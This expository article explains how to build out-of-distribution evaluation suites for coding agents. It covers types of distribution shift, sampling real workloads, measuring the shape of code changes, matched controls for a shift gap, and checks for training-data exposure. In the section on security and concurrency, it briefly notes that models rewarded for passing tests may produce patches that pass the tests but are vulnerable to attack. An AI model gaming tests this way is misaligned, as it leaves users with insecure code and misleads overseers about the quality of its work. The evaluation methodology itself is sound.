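# Constructing out-of-distribution evaluation suites for coding agents

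## What counts as out-of-distribution for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit the files of a software project and run commands, usually in response to a request in plain English. Developers judge these agents largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. The best-known benchmarks use popular languages, standard tools and public projects with good tests. An out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation suite deliberately tests an agent on tasks unlike those it was trained on, or unlike those it has already been tested on.

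A distribution, in the statistical sense used here, is a population of possible tasks, some common and some rare, from which any test is a sample. A task is out-of-distribution only relative to some other population. People often don't name that population, which causes a lot of confusion.

### One bug, from request to grade

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python's regular expressions, `$` matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end of the text, so the pattern also accepted usernames ending in a line break. The fix replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

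This bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how such a task works. The agent gets the text of the bug report and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It finds the right file, edits it and stops. Then two groups of hidden tests run. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and are meant to catch damage to the rest of the project. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

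The reference solution, which many papers call the "gold patch", is the developers' own patch, a change known to be correct. The model runs inside a scaffold, such as Claude Code, which gives it tools, keeps its context and runs its commands. A separate evaluation harness prepares the tasks, launches the agents and grades the results. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) strictly distinguishes the scaffold from the harness, because a score reflects a model together with its scaffold. It also warns that a task counts as "resolved" when its tests pass, which does not establish that the project's maintainers would accept the patch.

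### Relative to what?

The obvious reference distribution is the model's training data, but it is also the hardest to use because the developers of closed models do not publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found none that adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with its evaluations. The volume of data is a further obstacle. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of how language models fail on unfamiliar input, avoids this obstacle by training a toy model from scratch on clean short stories, so that it has essentially no exposure to typos, and then testing it on stories that contain them. Nobody outside the labs can do the same with a frontier coding model, so a claim that a task is new relative to training is usually what *State-of-the-art generalisation research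 in NLP* (2022) calls an "assumed shift", a shift that is plausible but has not been checked.

It is sometimes easier to show that a model is familiar with a task than to show that it isn't. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a Django task, the model produced details of the bug report word for word, along with the patch and its exact line numbers.

A team choosing an agent usually knows only which benchmarks the agent has already passed. Those benchmarks can serve as the reference distribution, though they are narrower than their labels suggest. Shayanfar and colleagues compared 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks by how widely the reference solution spreads across the repository, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central and complex the code it touches is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, even pairs with the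 same label. Among these benchmarks, "feature implementation" means changing existing functions in FeatBench and restoring at least 100 deleted lines in FeatureBench. All five benchmarks also cover only Python.

The reference distribution also changes over time. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Whatever mix of skill and exposure caused the rise, tasks of this kind are no longer new to an agent that scores 80% on them.

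The remaining reference is the work the agent has already done in deployment. It matters when a team wants to adopt an agent whose track record is with another team, or when the requests drift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied such drift for chat models. They split real user prompts by month, user group and region, fine-tuned small models on one slice, and compared each with a model trained on the slice the test prompts came from. The mismatched models lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons on average, as judged by another model. This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy or provide an estimate for large coding agents, but the study is decent evidence that requests change without anybody deciding to change them.

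What a model could have learned depends only on its training data. Past deployment and the benchmarks it has passed add to what people know about it, but an agent that has closed four hundred tickets has not learned from them unless its scaffold saves notes or its developer later trains on the sessions. A kind of work can therefore be unfamiliar to the model even when its users know how well the model does it.

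Suppose a bank adopted an agent with good scores on Python benchmarks and has spent six months using it to edit rule files in the bank's own configuration language.

| Task | Against the training data | Against the Python benchmarks | Against past work at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Django username bug | Familiar | Familiar | New |
| A bug in a Linux device driver, written in C | Probably familiar | New | New |
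| One more change to the bank's rule files | Almost certainly new | New | Familiar |

If the Python scores are the only evidence available, we can fairly call the driver bug out-of-distribution. However, it is not a valid test of whether the model can handle things it has never seen.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

The vocabulary for describing such differences is older than coding agents. Let x be the input and y the correct output. The probability of meeting a particular pair factors as

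P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) describes which inputs turn up and P(y | x) describes which outputs are right for a given input. A distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between a reference and a target. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using the same names for different things and proposed standard definitions. For problems in which the input determines the output, they are:

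- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- **Concept shift:** P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same.

When both change at once they gave the case no name of its own, and remarked that it was so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. (The 2022 survey calls it "full shift".)

A common example of covariate shift, given in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The labels stay the same, but the images look very different. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* illustrates concept shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Researchers working on domain adaptation, which means fitting a model made for one kind of text to another, used the same ideas in machine translation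 and sentiment analysis, and the ideas were soon applied to source code. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts, includes code completion across different codebases, and *CodeS* (2022) defines shifts by task, programmer, time period, token frequency and syntax tree.

In that work x was a piece of source code, which is too narrow for an agent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, counts the interaction protocol, the goals and the scoring rule of a language-model evaluation as parts of its distribution. So x should cover everything the agent has to work with: the request, the repository, the tools, and the feedback the tools return. Since many different patches can fix the same bug, P(y | x) is best read as describing which changes count as correct given x.

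Because x covers so much, a covariate shift is easy to construct. For example, the username bug could be placed in a company's private web framework, written in the company's own language. The syntax and commands would be unfamiliar to the agent, but it would still have to refuse a name that ends in a line break. However, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when two distributions do not overlap, the change in P(y | x) is ill-defined, because the reference contains no correct answers for inputs that never occur in it. For a wholly unseen language, then, the claim that the rule stayed the same is about the behaviour the request requires, and it cannot be estimated from data.

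Concept shift can occur with the same Django repository and a one-line report that the username check allows a trailing line break. One company wants such usernames rejected, while another wants the line break silently removed because its customers paste usernames from spreadsheets. The request, code and tools are identical, but the correct patches differ. If the second company writes its policy into the repository, x now contains the information that separates the two cases, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The survey describes the same technique for language tasks, where researchers add a domain label to the input. This matters when writing tasks, because if the right answer depends on information the agent could not have found, a failure mostly reflects an unlucky guess.

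A milder concept shift occurs almost every time an agent moves from a benchmark to real work, because a correct change is then one that a maintainer will merge rather than one that passes the hidden tests.

### What each axis changes

An axis is one kind of unfamiliarity that a suite varies on purpose. The usual ones disturb different parts of the picture.

Unfamiliar languages and build tools (which turn source code into runnable programs) make the input itself rare. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, note that companies depend on internal languages, private configuration files and local tool conventions that are missing from public text. To represent these, they use deliberately odd languages such as Brainfuck, which they describe as "controlled proxies" rather than realistic targets. Six agents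 that scored within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 88 points on these languages.

Very large repositories can be out-of-distribution because of their size, even when each file looks ordinary and is written in a language the model knows well. The agent can read only a small part of the repository, and the file with the bug is harder to find.

An agent working on the username bug in Django can run the project's existing tests to see whether its edit broke anything. Deleting those tests leaves the request and the faulty line unchanged but removes the agent's main way of noticing a mistake. This counts as a shift only because x includes feedback. The evaluator still needs hidden tests, or some other oracle (a way to decide whether a result is correct), to grade the work.

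In security and concurrency tasks, the condition that a patch must meet changes, but P(x) may hardly move relative to the training data, because public code is full of password checks and of locks that keep simultaneous operations apart. For example, a sign-up page might check whether a username is free and then save it. This works when requests arrive one at a time, but when two arrive together, both can find the name free and save it. An ordinary test, which sends one request and checks one reply, passes whether or not the code has this bug. Security has the same structure, except that the failure depends on an input chosen by an attacker rather than on chance timing. In Django's username bug, for instance, the regression tests passed with the faulty `$` in place because none of them depended on the one character that mattered.

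Requiring patches to withstand attack is a concept shift relative to benchmarks that required only passing ordinary tests. It is also fair to say that correctness never changed and that ordinary tests were always a poor measure of it. Under either description, a score earned on ordinary tests does not carry over. Whether there is also a shift relative to training depends on what the training rewarded, which outsiders rarely know. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that models and their developers may specialise to whatever a scoring rule measures. If training rewarded passing tests, patches that pass them but are vulnerable to attack would be unsurprising.

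### Two inferences, two suites

People want an OOD suite to help them infer either how much of an agent's skill on familiar work carries over to a particular kind of unfamiliar work, or how well the agent will do in a given deployment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) separates these two kinds of inference in more general terms. Under the right sampling conditions, a score estimates a model's expected error on the problem that the test data represent, but a claim about a broader ability needs further argument.

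A suite that tests transfer should change one thing at a time. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) illustrates this, although it tests methods for predicting whether a model's judgement of code is right, not coding agents. It uses the same problems in Python, C++ and Java to isolate the effect of language, and separately moves between two benchmarks with different kinds of problem. For one of the two models, one method was the most robust when the language changed, but no method transferred reliably between benchmarks. Robustness to one shift was poor evidence of robustness to another, which is a good reason to report results for each kind of shift separately. A transfer suite can use artificial tasks, but it needs familiar versions of the same tasks as controls.

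A sample used for forecasting should resemble the intended work, with familiar and unfamiliar tasks in their true proportions. Suppose an agent solves 80% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. A transfer suite with 100 of each would show the 40-point gap, and its overall average would be 60%. But if only a tenth of a company's tickets are unfamiliar, the agent would solve about 76% of all tickets, so 60% would be a bad forecast. A random sample of 200 of the company's tickets would give a good forecast, but only about 20 of them would be unfamiliar. If the agent solved 8 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on unfamiliar work would run from roughly 22% to 61%, which is too wide to conclude much from about transfer.

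The best material for the forecasting suite also tends to be private. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which introduces an openly published benchmark, notes that tasks from real production sessions reflect how people use an agent. But when a vendor keeps a benchmark built from such tasks closed, outsiders cannot inspect the mix of tasks, rule out that the selection favours the vendor's own agent, or confirm that the mix resembles anyone else's work.

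## Describing the target workload and choosing what to vary

Building a suite starts with the work that people intend to give the agent. The builder samples real requests and completed changes, describes them, and compares them with the benchmarks the agent has already passed. The suite should then vary the conditions that those benchmarks barely cover and those in which a failure would do serious harm.

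The target workload is the mix of requests, repositories and conditions the agent will meet in use. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, define a target by its users, the product they work in, a rule for which sessions count, and the dates of measurement. In their data, 50.9% of sessions consisted of a single message, so a rule that counts all sessions would define a quite different workload from one that counts only long sessions.

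### What developers ask for

Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside those editors. A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 kinds of request. Bug fixes made up 25.9% and new features 18.9%, about 45% in total, compared with 93.8% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The other messages asked the agent to explain the project's code, answer general programming questions, plan, review, restructure code or run commands. The percentages are approximate, because three classifier models agreed on only about 76% of labels and nobody checked them against a full set of human labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

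Other companies can't simply reuse these figures. Slinko and colleagues ran the same classifier over three public collections of sessions and found a different mix in each. One had a larger share of planning, while another consisted mostly of commands to run and short operational messages. A team with no logs of its own can start from the closest public collection, provided it discloses the substitution.

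One of those collections, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 prompts from 707 public repositories. The repositories' developers had installed a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the commits (recorded code changes) they led to. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts. Git operations followed at 12.6%, then writing new code and debugging at 12.1% each, and 31.5% of prompts went into a catch-all category. Yet in the JetBrains analysis of long sessions from the same collection, running commands and planning dominated. The labels probably explain part of the disagreement, since *SWE-chat* had no category for planning. A builder should therefore settle on the categories before measuring anything, and apply the same ones to the logs and the benchmarks.

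SWE-chat links each session to commits, so it also shows how much of the agents' code was kept. Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit, or 65.4% excluding lines that the agent itself later rewrote. The overall figure was 44.3% in the April 2026 release, but the rise is poor evidence that agents improved, because the number of repositories more than tripled between releases and the mix of agents changed. Since many agent-written lines never reached a commit, a suite's reference solution should be the commit rather than the agent's output.

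Workloads also change quickly, so a description of one needs a date. The share of SWE-chat sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

### From a log to a task

How a log is converted into tasks affects what the suite measures. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that Meta used to build Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks from the company's monorepo (one repository that holds many projects). The most common language in the tasks is Hack, which Meta derived from PHP. Refactoring and feature requests are the largest categories, each making up no more than a quarter of the total.

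Each Harvest task gives the agent a developer's prompt word for word. Many of these prompts rely on knowledge of internal names, or instruct the agent to find an existing example in the code and follow it. Meta's build tools and search indexes expire, so the pipeline can't use an old snapshot of the repository. Instead, it undoes the developer's merged change in the current code, and the agent has to make it again. One classifier removes requests that tests could not grade, and another removes tests unrelated to the change. The remaining tests run three times on the code without the change, twice to warm up the build system and once to confirm that they fail. Five frontier models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks.

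Harvest uses only conversations in which the developer sent a single message. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, argue that the right unit is a work episode, meaning all the sessions and commits that serve one engineering goal. Their pipeline, SessionFarmer, links successive commits made within 24 hours of each other if they share an open session. A language model then discards sessions that contributed nothing to the code, such as a side question in another window, and splits the rest by goal. Finally, an agent writes one self-contained request from the whole conversation.

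In 87.6% of the resulting tasks, the requirements depended on something the developer wrote after the first message, and about 14% of tasks spanned several sessions. For the 34 public tasks that spanned several sessions, a request written from the first message alone covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for one written from the first session and 75% for one written from the full episode. Four engineers audited a sample of tasks rebuilt from their own company's code and accepted the episode boundaries in 94.6% of reviews.

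SessionFarmer keeps only changes of 100 to 5,000 lines, though, while the median change in Harvest is 39 lines. A team that copied SessionFarmer's pipeline without changing this filter would exclude at least half of Harvest, as well as the two-character fix to Django's username check.

The wording of the request is a separate decision. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% gave only the problem, sometimes with incidental context such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests. The average solve rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points, and the ranking changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second.

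Casual wording had no significant effect. For bug fixes, describing the desired behaviour in the request raised scores by about 8 points, while reproduction steps and details of the user's environment added almost nothing. The seven models did not include the strongest available, for which the drop might be smaller. The hidden tests also stayed the same when information was removed from the requests, so some of the extra failures may be sensible guesses that the tests rejected.

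In a pilot, Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three successive messages, keeping every requirement. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but success rates did not consistently rise or fall. So it seems that missing information lowers success rates, while late information mainly raises costs. A suite can reasonably put a whole episode into one request, as long as the request contains everything the developer had told the agent by the end and the tests require nothing more. The resulting cost figures will probably be too low.

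### What the logs leave out

Logs of agent use contain only the requests that people already trust agents with. If the engineers at the bank from the previous section never let the agent work on the code that stops two payments from interfering with each other, the logs will contain no concurrency tasks. A suite sampled from those logs will then omit the tasks where the bank knows least about how the agent performs.

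The remedy is to sample completed changes from all developers, including those who never use an agent. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend keeping the original request, the code before the change, the accepted patch, the available tests and a record of what the developer knew at the start. They advise listing the changes that have no written request or no tests as gaps in coverage, because silently dropping them could make the suite easier than the real work.

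The logs also leave out some failures, because SWE-chat doesn't capture a session if the user threw away everything the agent produced. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions went unrecorded and would have scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. The dataset includes no proprietary enterprise code, on which an agent may do better or worse than on public code.

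Harvest has a subtler bias toward tasks on which Meta's own assistant had already been of some use, because every task comes from a conversation whose code reached a merged change. The pipeline started with tens of thousands of changes and dropped ambiguous requests, documentation, user interface work, and any task without a test that reliably fails before the change. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their solve rates likely describe cleaner and better-specified work than Meta's traffic as a whole.

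Privacy limits what a team can collect and share, because prompts can contain customers' names, passwords and unannounced plans. Slinko and colleagues analysed only the users' messages, without any code or agent output, and reported only totals. Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers and another to remove credentials such as access keys, although neither would reliably catch a trade secret described in ordinary words. Meta can't publish Harvest's tasks, so it published the method. A company in that position can usually still publish counts that describe its workload, and these are enough for outsiders to see how closely that workload resembles their own.

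### Measuring the shape of a change

Two changes labelled "bug fix" may have little in common. Shayanfar and colleagues describe a completed change with seven numbers, which they call its Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile. They calculate these numbers from the reference solution and the repository's structure and history.

As an example, take an invented patch that makes a sign-up page remove line breaks from usernames. It touches three files:

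| File | Lines added | Lines deleted | Share of all changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accounts/validators.py` | 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| `accounts/forms/signup.py` | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| `config/settings.py` | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |

**Normalised entropy** measures how evenly the edit is spread over the files. If a patch touches n files and pₖ is the share of changed lines in file k, then

H = −(1 / log₂ n) · Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

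For this patch, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Dividing by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 gives 0.95, so the edit is spread almost evenly across the three files. A patch to one file scores 0 by definition. Two equally edited files and ten equally edited files both score 1, so we need to read the normalized entropy together with the number of files.

**Radius** is the fraction of the repository's directories that contain a changed file, directly or in a subdirectory. The patch's changed files are in `accounts`, `accounts/forms` and `config`, so in a repository with 60 directories its radius is 3/60, or 0.05. Entropy and radius together make up Spread.

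**Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by all changed lines, which here is 15/20, or 0.75. "Added share" would be a clearer name, because the ratio doesn't measure how unfamiliar the code is. A hundred routine lines of new Python would score 1, while replacing one line in the bank's private rule language would score 0.5. FeatureBench tasks, which restore deleted code, score close to 1, and about a third of the lines they restore are comments and documentation.

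The remaining four numbers make up Centrality. Each is a share of some total for the whole repository:

- **Fan-in:** the share of imports between the repository's modules that point to the modules whose functions the patch changes.
- **Fan-out:** the share of those imports that the changed modules themselves make.
- **Churn:** the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched any of the patched files.
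- **Mass:** the share of the repository's total function "mass", which combines a function's length with the number of paths through it, that belongs to the changed functions.

If the modules import one another 1,000 times and 120 of those imports point to the patched modules, the fan-in is 0.12. A high value means a lot of code depends on the patched modules, though that code may not need to change.

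Shayanfar and colleagues computed these profiles for the 2,487 tasks in their comparison: 1,401 from FEA-Bench, 500 from SWE-bench Verified, 230 from SWE-Gym Lite, 200 from FeatureBench and 156 from FeatBench. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mainly of bug reports, but they differed on Spread, Novelty and Centrality. FeatBench is labeled a feature benchmark, but its added share was closer to that of the bug fixes in SWE-Gym Lite than to that of the other two feature benchmarks.

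These differences may affect scores. Across six agent configurations, solved attempts tended to involve changes with lower Spread and Centrality. The associations were modest (between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the analysis did not adjust for which benchmark a task came from. If a team's changes are more scattered or more central than those in its benchmarks, it has some reason to suspect that the benchmark scores overstate how well an agent would handle the team's changes.

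To check, the team computes the same numbers for its completed changes and puts both sets on a common scale, since scaling each set separately can hide the difference. Finding imports and functions in languages other than Python takes extra tooling. Files like the bank's rule files may have neither, but the team can still compute entropy, radius, added share and churn for them, because these need only the patch, the directory tree and the commit history.

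Matching profiles would show only that the changes have a similar structure. The seven numbers don't cover the language, the build tool, whether the code has tests, or whether an attacker or unlucky timing could break it. The team has to record these properties separately, and most of the axes come from them.

### Choosing axes with a coverage table

Suppose the bank samples 200 completed changes from all its developers over six months and compares them with the 300 public benchmark tasks on which its agent already has a score. It has the resources to build 200 new tasks, each with a familiar counterpart. All the numbers here are invented.

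| Axis | Level | Bank's changes | Benchmark tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | 124 | 300 | 0 |
| | Java | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| | Private rule language | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| Build tool | Standard | 150 | 300 | 0 |
| | In-house | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Repository size | Under a million lines | 171 | 300 | 0 |
| | Over a million lines | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing tests | Cover the changed code | 118 | 300 | 0 |
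| | Absent | 82 | 0 | 40 |
| What decides correctness | Ordinary behaviour | 189 | 288 | 0 |
| | Resistance to attack | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| | Behaviour under concurrency | 3 | 0 | 40 |

None of the benchmark tasks are in Java, but the bank doesn't need to build any because public Java benchmarks exist. The empty cell means that evidence is missing, not that Java is unfamiliar to the model, since a language this common is surely well represented in its training data.

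The rule language, the in-house build tool and the untested code belong in the suite because they are common at the bank and absent from the benchmarks. Security and concurrency account for only 11 of the 200 changes, but they belong too because a mistake there could let a stranger into an account or pay an invoice twice. Only 3 of the 200 changes involve concurrency, so the bank would have to sample about 2,700 changes at random to find 40. It therefore has to search its history for these rare tasks or write them. Slinko and colleagues recommend separate groups of tasks for requests that are rare but consequential, such as destructive commands, with their own counts and reported scores. A forecast for the whole workload would then have to weight each group's score by that group's share of the work.

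The bank leaves out very large repositories for now because it believes its developers usually notice quickly when the agent edits the wrong part of one. That belief could be wrong. The table should keep the row for very large repositories, with its zero, so that nobody later assumes the suite covered them.

Forty tasks per level is a compromise. If an agent solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%, which is narrow enough to detect a collapse in performance but too wide to detect a five-point difference.

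Counting each axis separately also doesn't show which properties occur together. Perhaps 31 of the 34 changes to rule files use the in-house build tool and 29 have no tests. If the agent does badly on tasks sampled from these changes, the bank can't tell whether the language, the tool or the missing tests are responsible. It therefore needs tasks with combinations that are rare in its history, such as a Python project that uses the in-house build tool, or rule files that come with tests.

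Requests for explanation, planning and review don't appear in the table, because they leave no completed change to sample. Explanation requests can still be tested. Slinko and colleagues generated questions about how a repository behaves and kept only those for which a script could produce supporting evidence from the code. They found no comparable way to check a plan or a code review automatically, and they advise reporting planning and review requests as uncovered until someone finds one.

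## Showing that a task is unfamiliar and not merely hard

Suppose the bank's agent solves 75% of its Python tasks and 40% of the new tasks in the private rule language. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the unfamiliar language caused the drop. The rule-language tasks may just be harder, the requests may have left out something the agent needed, or the hidden tests may have rejected correct answers.

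Poor instructions alone can cause a large drop in an agent's score. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) gave agents a problem statement, written requirements and the function names that the tests expect. When they removed everything except the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, even though the code was just as familiar as before. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, so some of the new failures were probably correct patches.

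Tasks can also be very hard in code the model knows. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 new change requests, written by engineers who knew the projects well and selected for difficulty against frontier models. The best of seven models scored 67.3%, and on the hardest task all seven scored below 3%. But nearly all the projects are public, and Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that their code is probably in the training data. They describe the benchmark as a test of problem solving in "familiar-looking code".

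### The shift gap

To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, the bank needs a matched control for each unfamiliar task, meaning a familiar version that is otherwise as similar as possible. For a rule that sends large payments to a second approver, the control could be the same rule written in Python, with the same request and the same test cases. (EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark of deliberately odd languages, uses Python as its baseline in this way.) With n pairs, the shift gap is

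G = (1/n) · Σ [y(cᵢ) − y(uᵢ)],

where y(cᵢ) is 1 if the agent solves control i and 0 if it fails, and y(uᵢ) is the same for the unfamiliar version. Here are invented results for 40 pairs:

| | Solved in the rule language | Failed in the rule language |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in Python** | 14 | 16 |
| **Failed in Python** | 2 | 8 |

The agent solved 30 controls (75%) and 16 unfamiliar tasks (40%), a gap of 35 points with a 95% interval of about 17 to 53 points. In the eight pairs where the agent failed both versions, the failures may be unrelated to the rule language. The evidence for a shift comes from comparing the 16 pairs where it solved only the Python version with the two where it solved only the unfamiliar version.

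Two requests with identical wording may not be equally complete. If a request doesn't specify how to round a payment, a Python programmer would probably follow a common convention, but the bank's rule language may have its own convention that the repository doesn't document. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbade their task writers to create difficulty this way. They allowed unwritten conventions only if the agent could discover them from the repository, and ruled out tasks that accept only one implementation when the request doesn't indicate which.

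The builder also has to choose the pairs before seeing how agents do on the unfamiliar versions. If the bank wrote 100 pairs and kept the 40 whose rule-language version its agent failed, it would get a large gap even if the language made no difference, because some of those failures would be due to chance. Selecting for difficulty is reasonable for a benchmark that ranks models, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* does, but it would invalidate a measurement of the shift gap.

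### Matching tasks that already exist

When builders can't write both versions of a task, they have to find existing tasks that resemble each other. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* to test whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified than on similar work outside it. They sampled 200 of the benchmark's tasks and looked for a comparable bug fix in the same repository for each. The two fixes had to be merged within a year of each other, their bug reports could differ in length by at most 200 words, and the number of files they changed could differ by at most one. From the candidates that met these limits, an algorithm chose the pairs with the smallest total difference in properties such as patch size and number of test files.

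They found partners for 199 tasks without looking at any model's answers. To check the match, they compared the two groups' averages on ten properties, and every difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then had to name the files each fix had changed, given only the repository's name and the bug report. Only 100 pairs remained after excluding the many in which at least one report already named a correct file, and one in which both reports described the same bug. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. The 95% intervals for the gaps were −3 to +23 points and −7 to +21 points, respectively, so the results are consistent with either a sizeable benchmark advantage or none. With this much variation, a study would need roughly 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting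 a true gap of 10 points.

Careful matching also couldn't make the comparison tasks new to the models. They were public and all predated GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the comparison was between tasks inside and outside a famous benchmark, and the model may have seen both.

### Where unfamiliar material comes from

**Scarcity in public code.** The bank could search public repositories for its rule language. Finding nothing would be decent evidence that the language is unfamiliar, but AI developers also train on licensed and machine-generated code, which a public search won't find. Rare languages can also be harder to use. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands and no functions, so even simple programs are long. SWE-bench Pro takes its public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone distributing a modified version to share its source under the same terms.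 Deng and colleagues expect this to keep the code out of commercial training data. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies training the models can confirm it.

**Tasks dated after training.** Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long technical review, states the rule for task t and model m as

eligible(t, m) ⟺ first_public_at(t) > training_cutoff(m).

A task should be dated by its underlying material, not by the benchmark that collected it. If a model's cutoff is June and developers discussed a bug in May but merged the fix in August, the model may have seen the discussion, which might contain the answer. Whether a task is new also depends on the model's cutoff. Jarmak cites work by Jain and colleagues (2024) in which some model families did much worse on coding problems published after their cutoffs. A recent task usually comes from an old repository, though.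 In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 82 of the 100 tasks start from code committed in August or September 2026, but the projects themselves are familiar.

Private tasks use code that has never been public, so it can't enter training through ordinary web scraping. The code may still be familiar, though, because a startup's private website may be mostly Django. Testing a closed model also sends the task to its developer's servers. Private tasks may also differ in difficulty from public ones. On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored higher on the full pool of tasks than on the public subset, because the private part contained proportionally more easy tasks. Exposure to the public tasks would normally make the public score the higher one.

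A private mirror repeats a public suite's collection procedure on new tasks and keeps them secret. This is a good way to measure how exposure to the public tasks affects scores, although a mirror of a Python benchmark still tests Python. Jarmak describes a mirror that Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for a school arithmetic benchmark. Accuracy was up to eight points lower on the mirror than on the original, but it barely fell for many frontier models, so a correction measured on one model shouldn't be applied to another. Mirrors are expensive to build, and they lose their value if developers repeatedly tune agents against them.

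The builder could rewrite the Django username bug without changing the code's behaviour, by renaming classes and variables, moving the code to other files and rewording the report. The original is then an almost perfect control. However, a model that knows the fix may still recognise the faulty `$`, so a small performance gap between the two versions wouldn't prove that it had worked out the answer. A large gap might only mean that the new names were less informative. Rewrites are therefore more useful for measuring reliance on surface details than for measuring performance on unfamiliar work.

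Writing a task from scratch keeps its exact solution out of older training data, but the author may unknowingly reproduce a well-known exercise. An audit for this problem found no evidence that the 185 newly written programming tasks in *CodeAssay* (2026) derived from HumanEval or MBPP, two widely circulated collections of short Python problems. Inventing a language makes a task less familiar still, but if the language has ordinary loops and functions under new names, a model can mostly translate from a language it was trained on.

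The bank's best option is probably to build the tasks in its own rule language and write Python versions as controls. The language is private and little code exists in it, but the controls are still needed to account for the tasks' difficulty.

### Checking for exposure

Someone who holds the training data can search it for the test tasks. *AssetForge* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for business-automation agents, compares two training files of 6,000 records each with the 600 public tasks of its test benchmark and finds no exact copies or similar wording. The check covers only those two files, not what the underlying models learned earlier.

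Researchers who can't see a model's training data have to search public data instead. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public software benchmark datasets, had a language model review the closest pairs, and found no duplicates. This is useful evidence that the tasks are original, but we can infer little from it about the training data.

Another method is to ask a model to reproduce the solution. A word-for-word answer, like the one OpenAI got from Gemini 3 Flash, is strong evidence that the model has seen the solution, but failing to get one is weak evidence that the task is new to it. Yang and colleagues built a program to detect when a model had reproduced key lines of a patch. Human reviewers found five responses that contained details specific to the patch, and the program caught only one.

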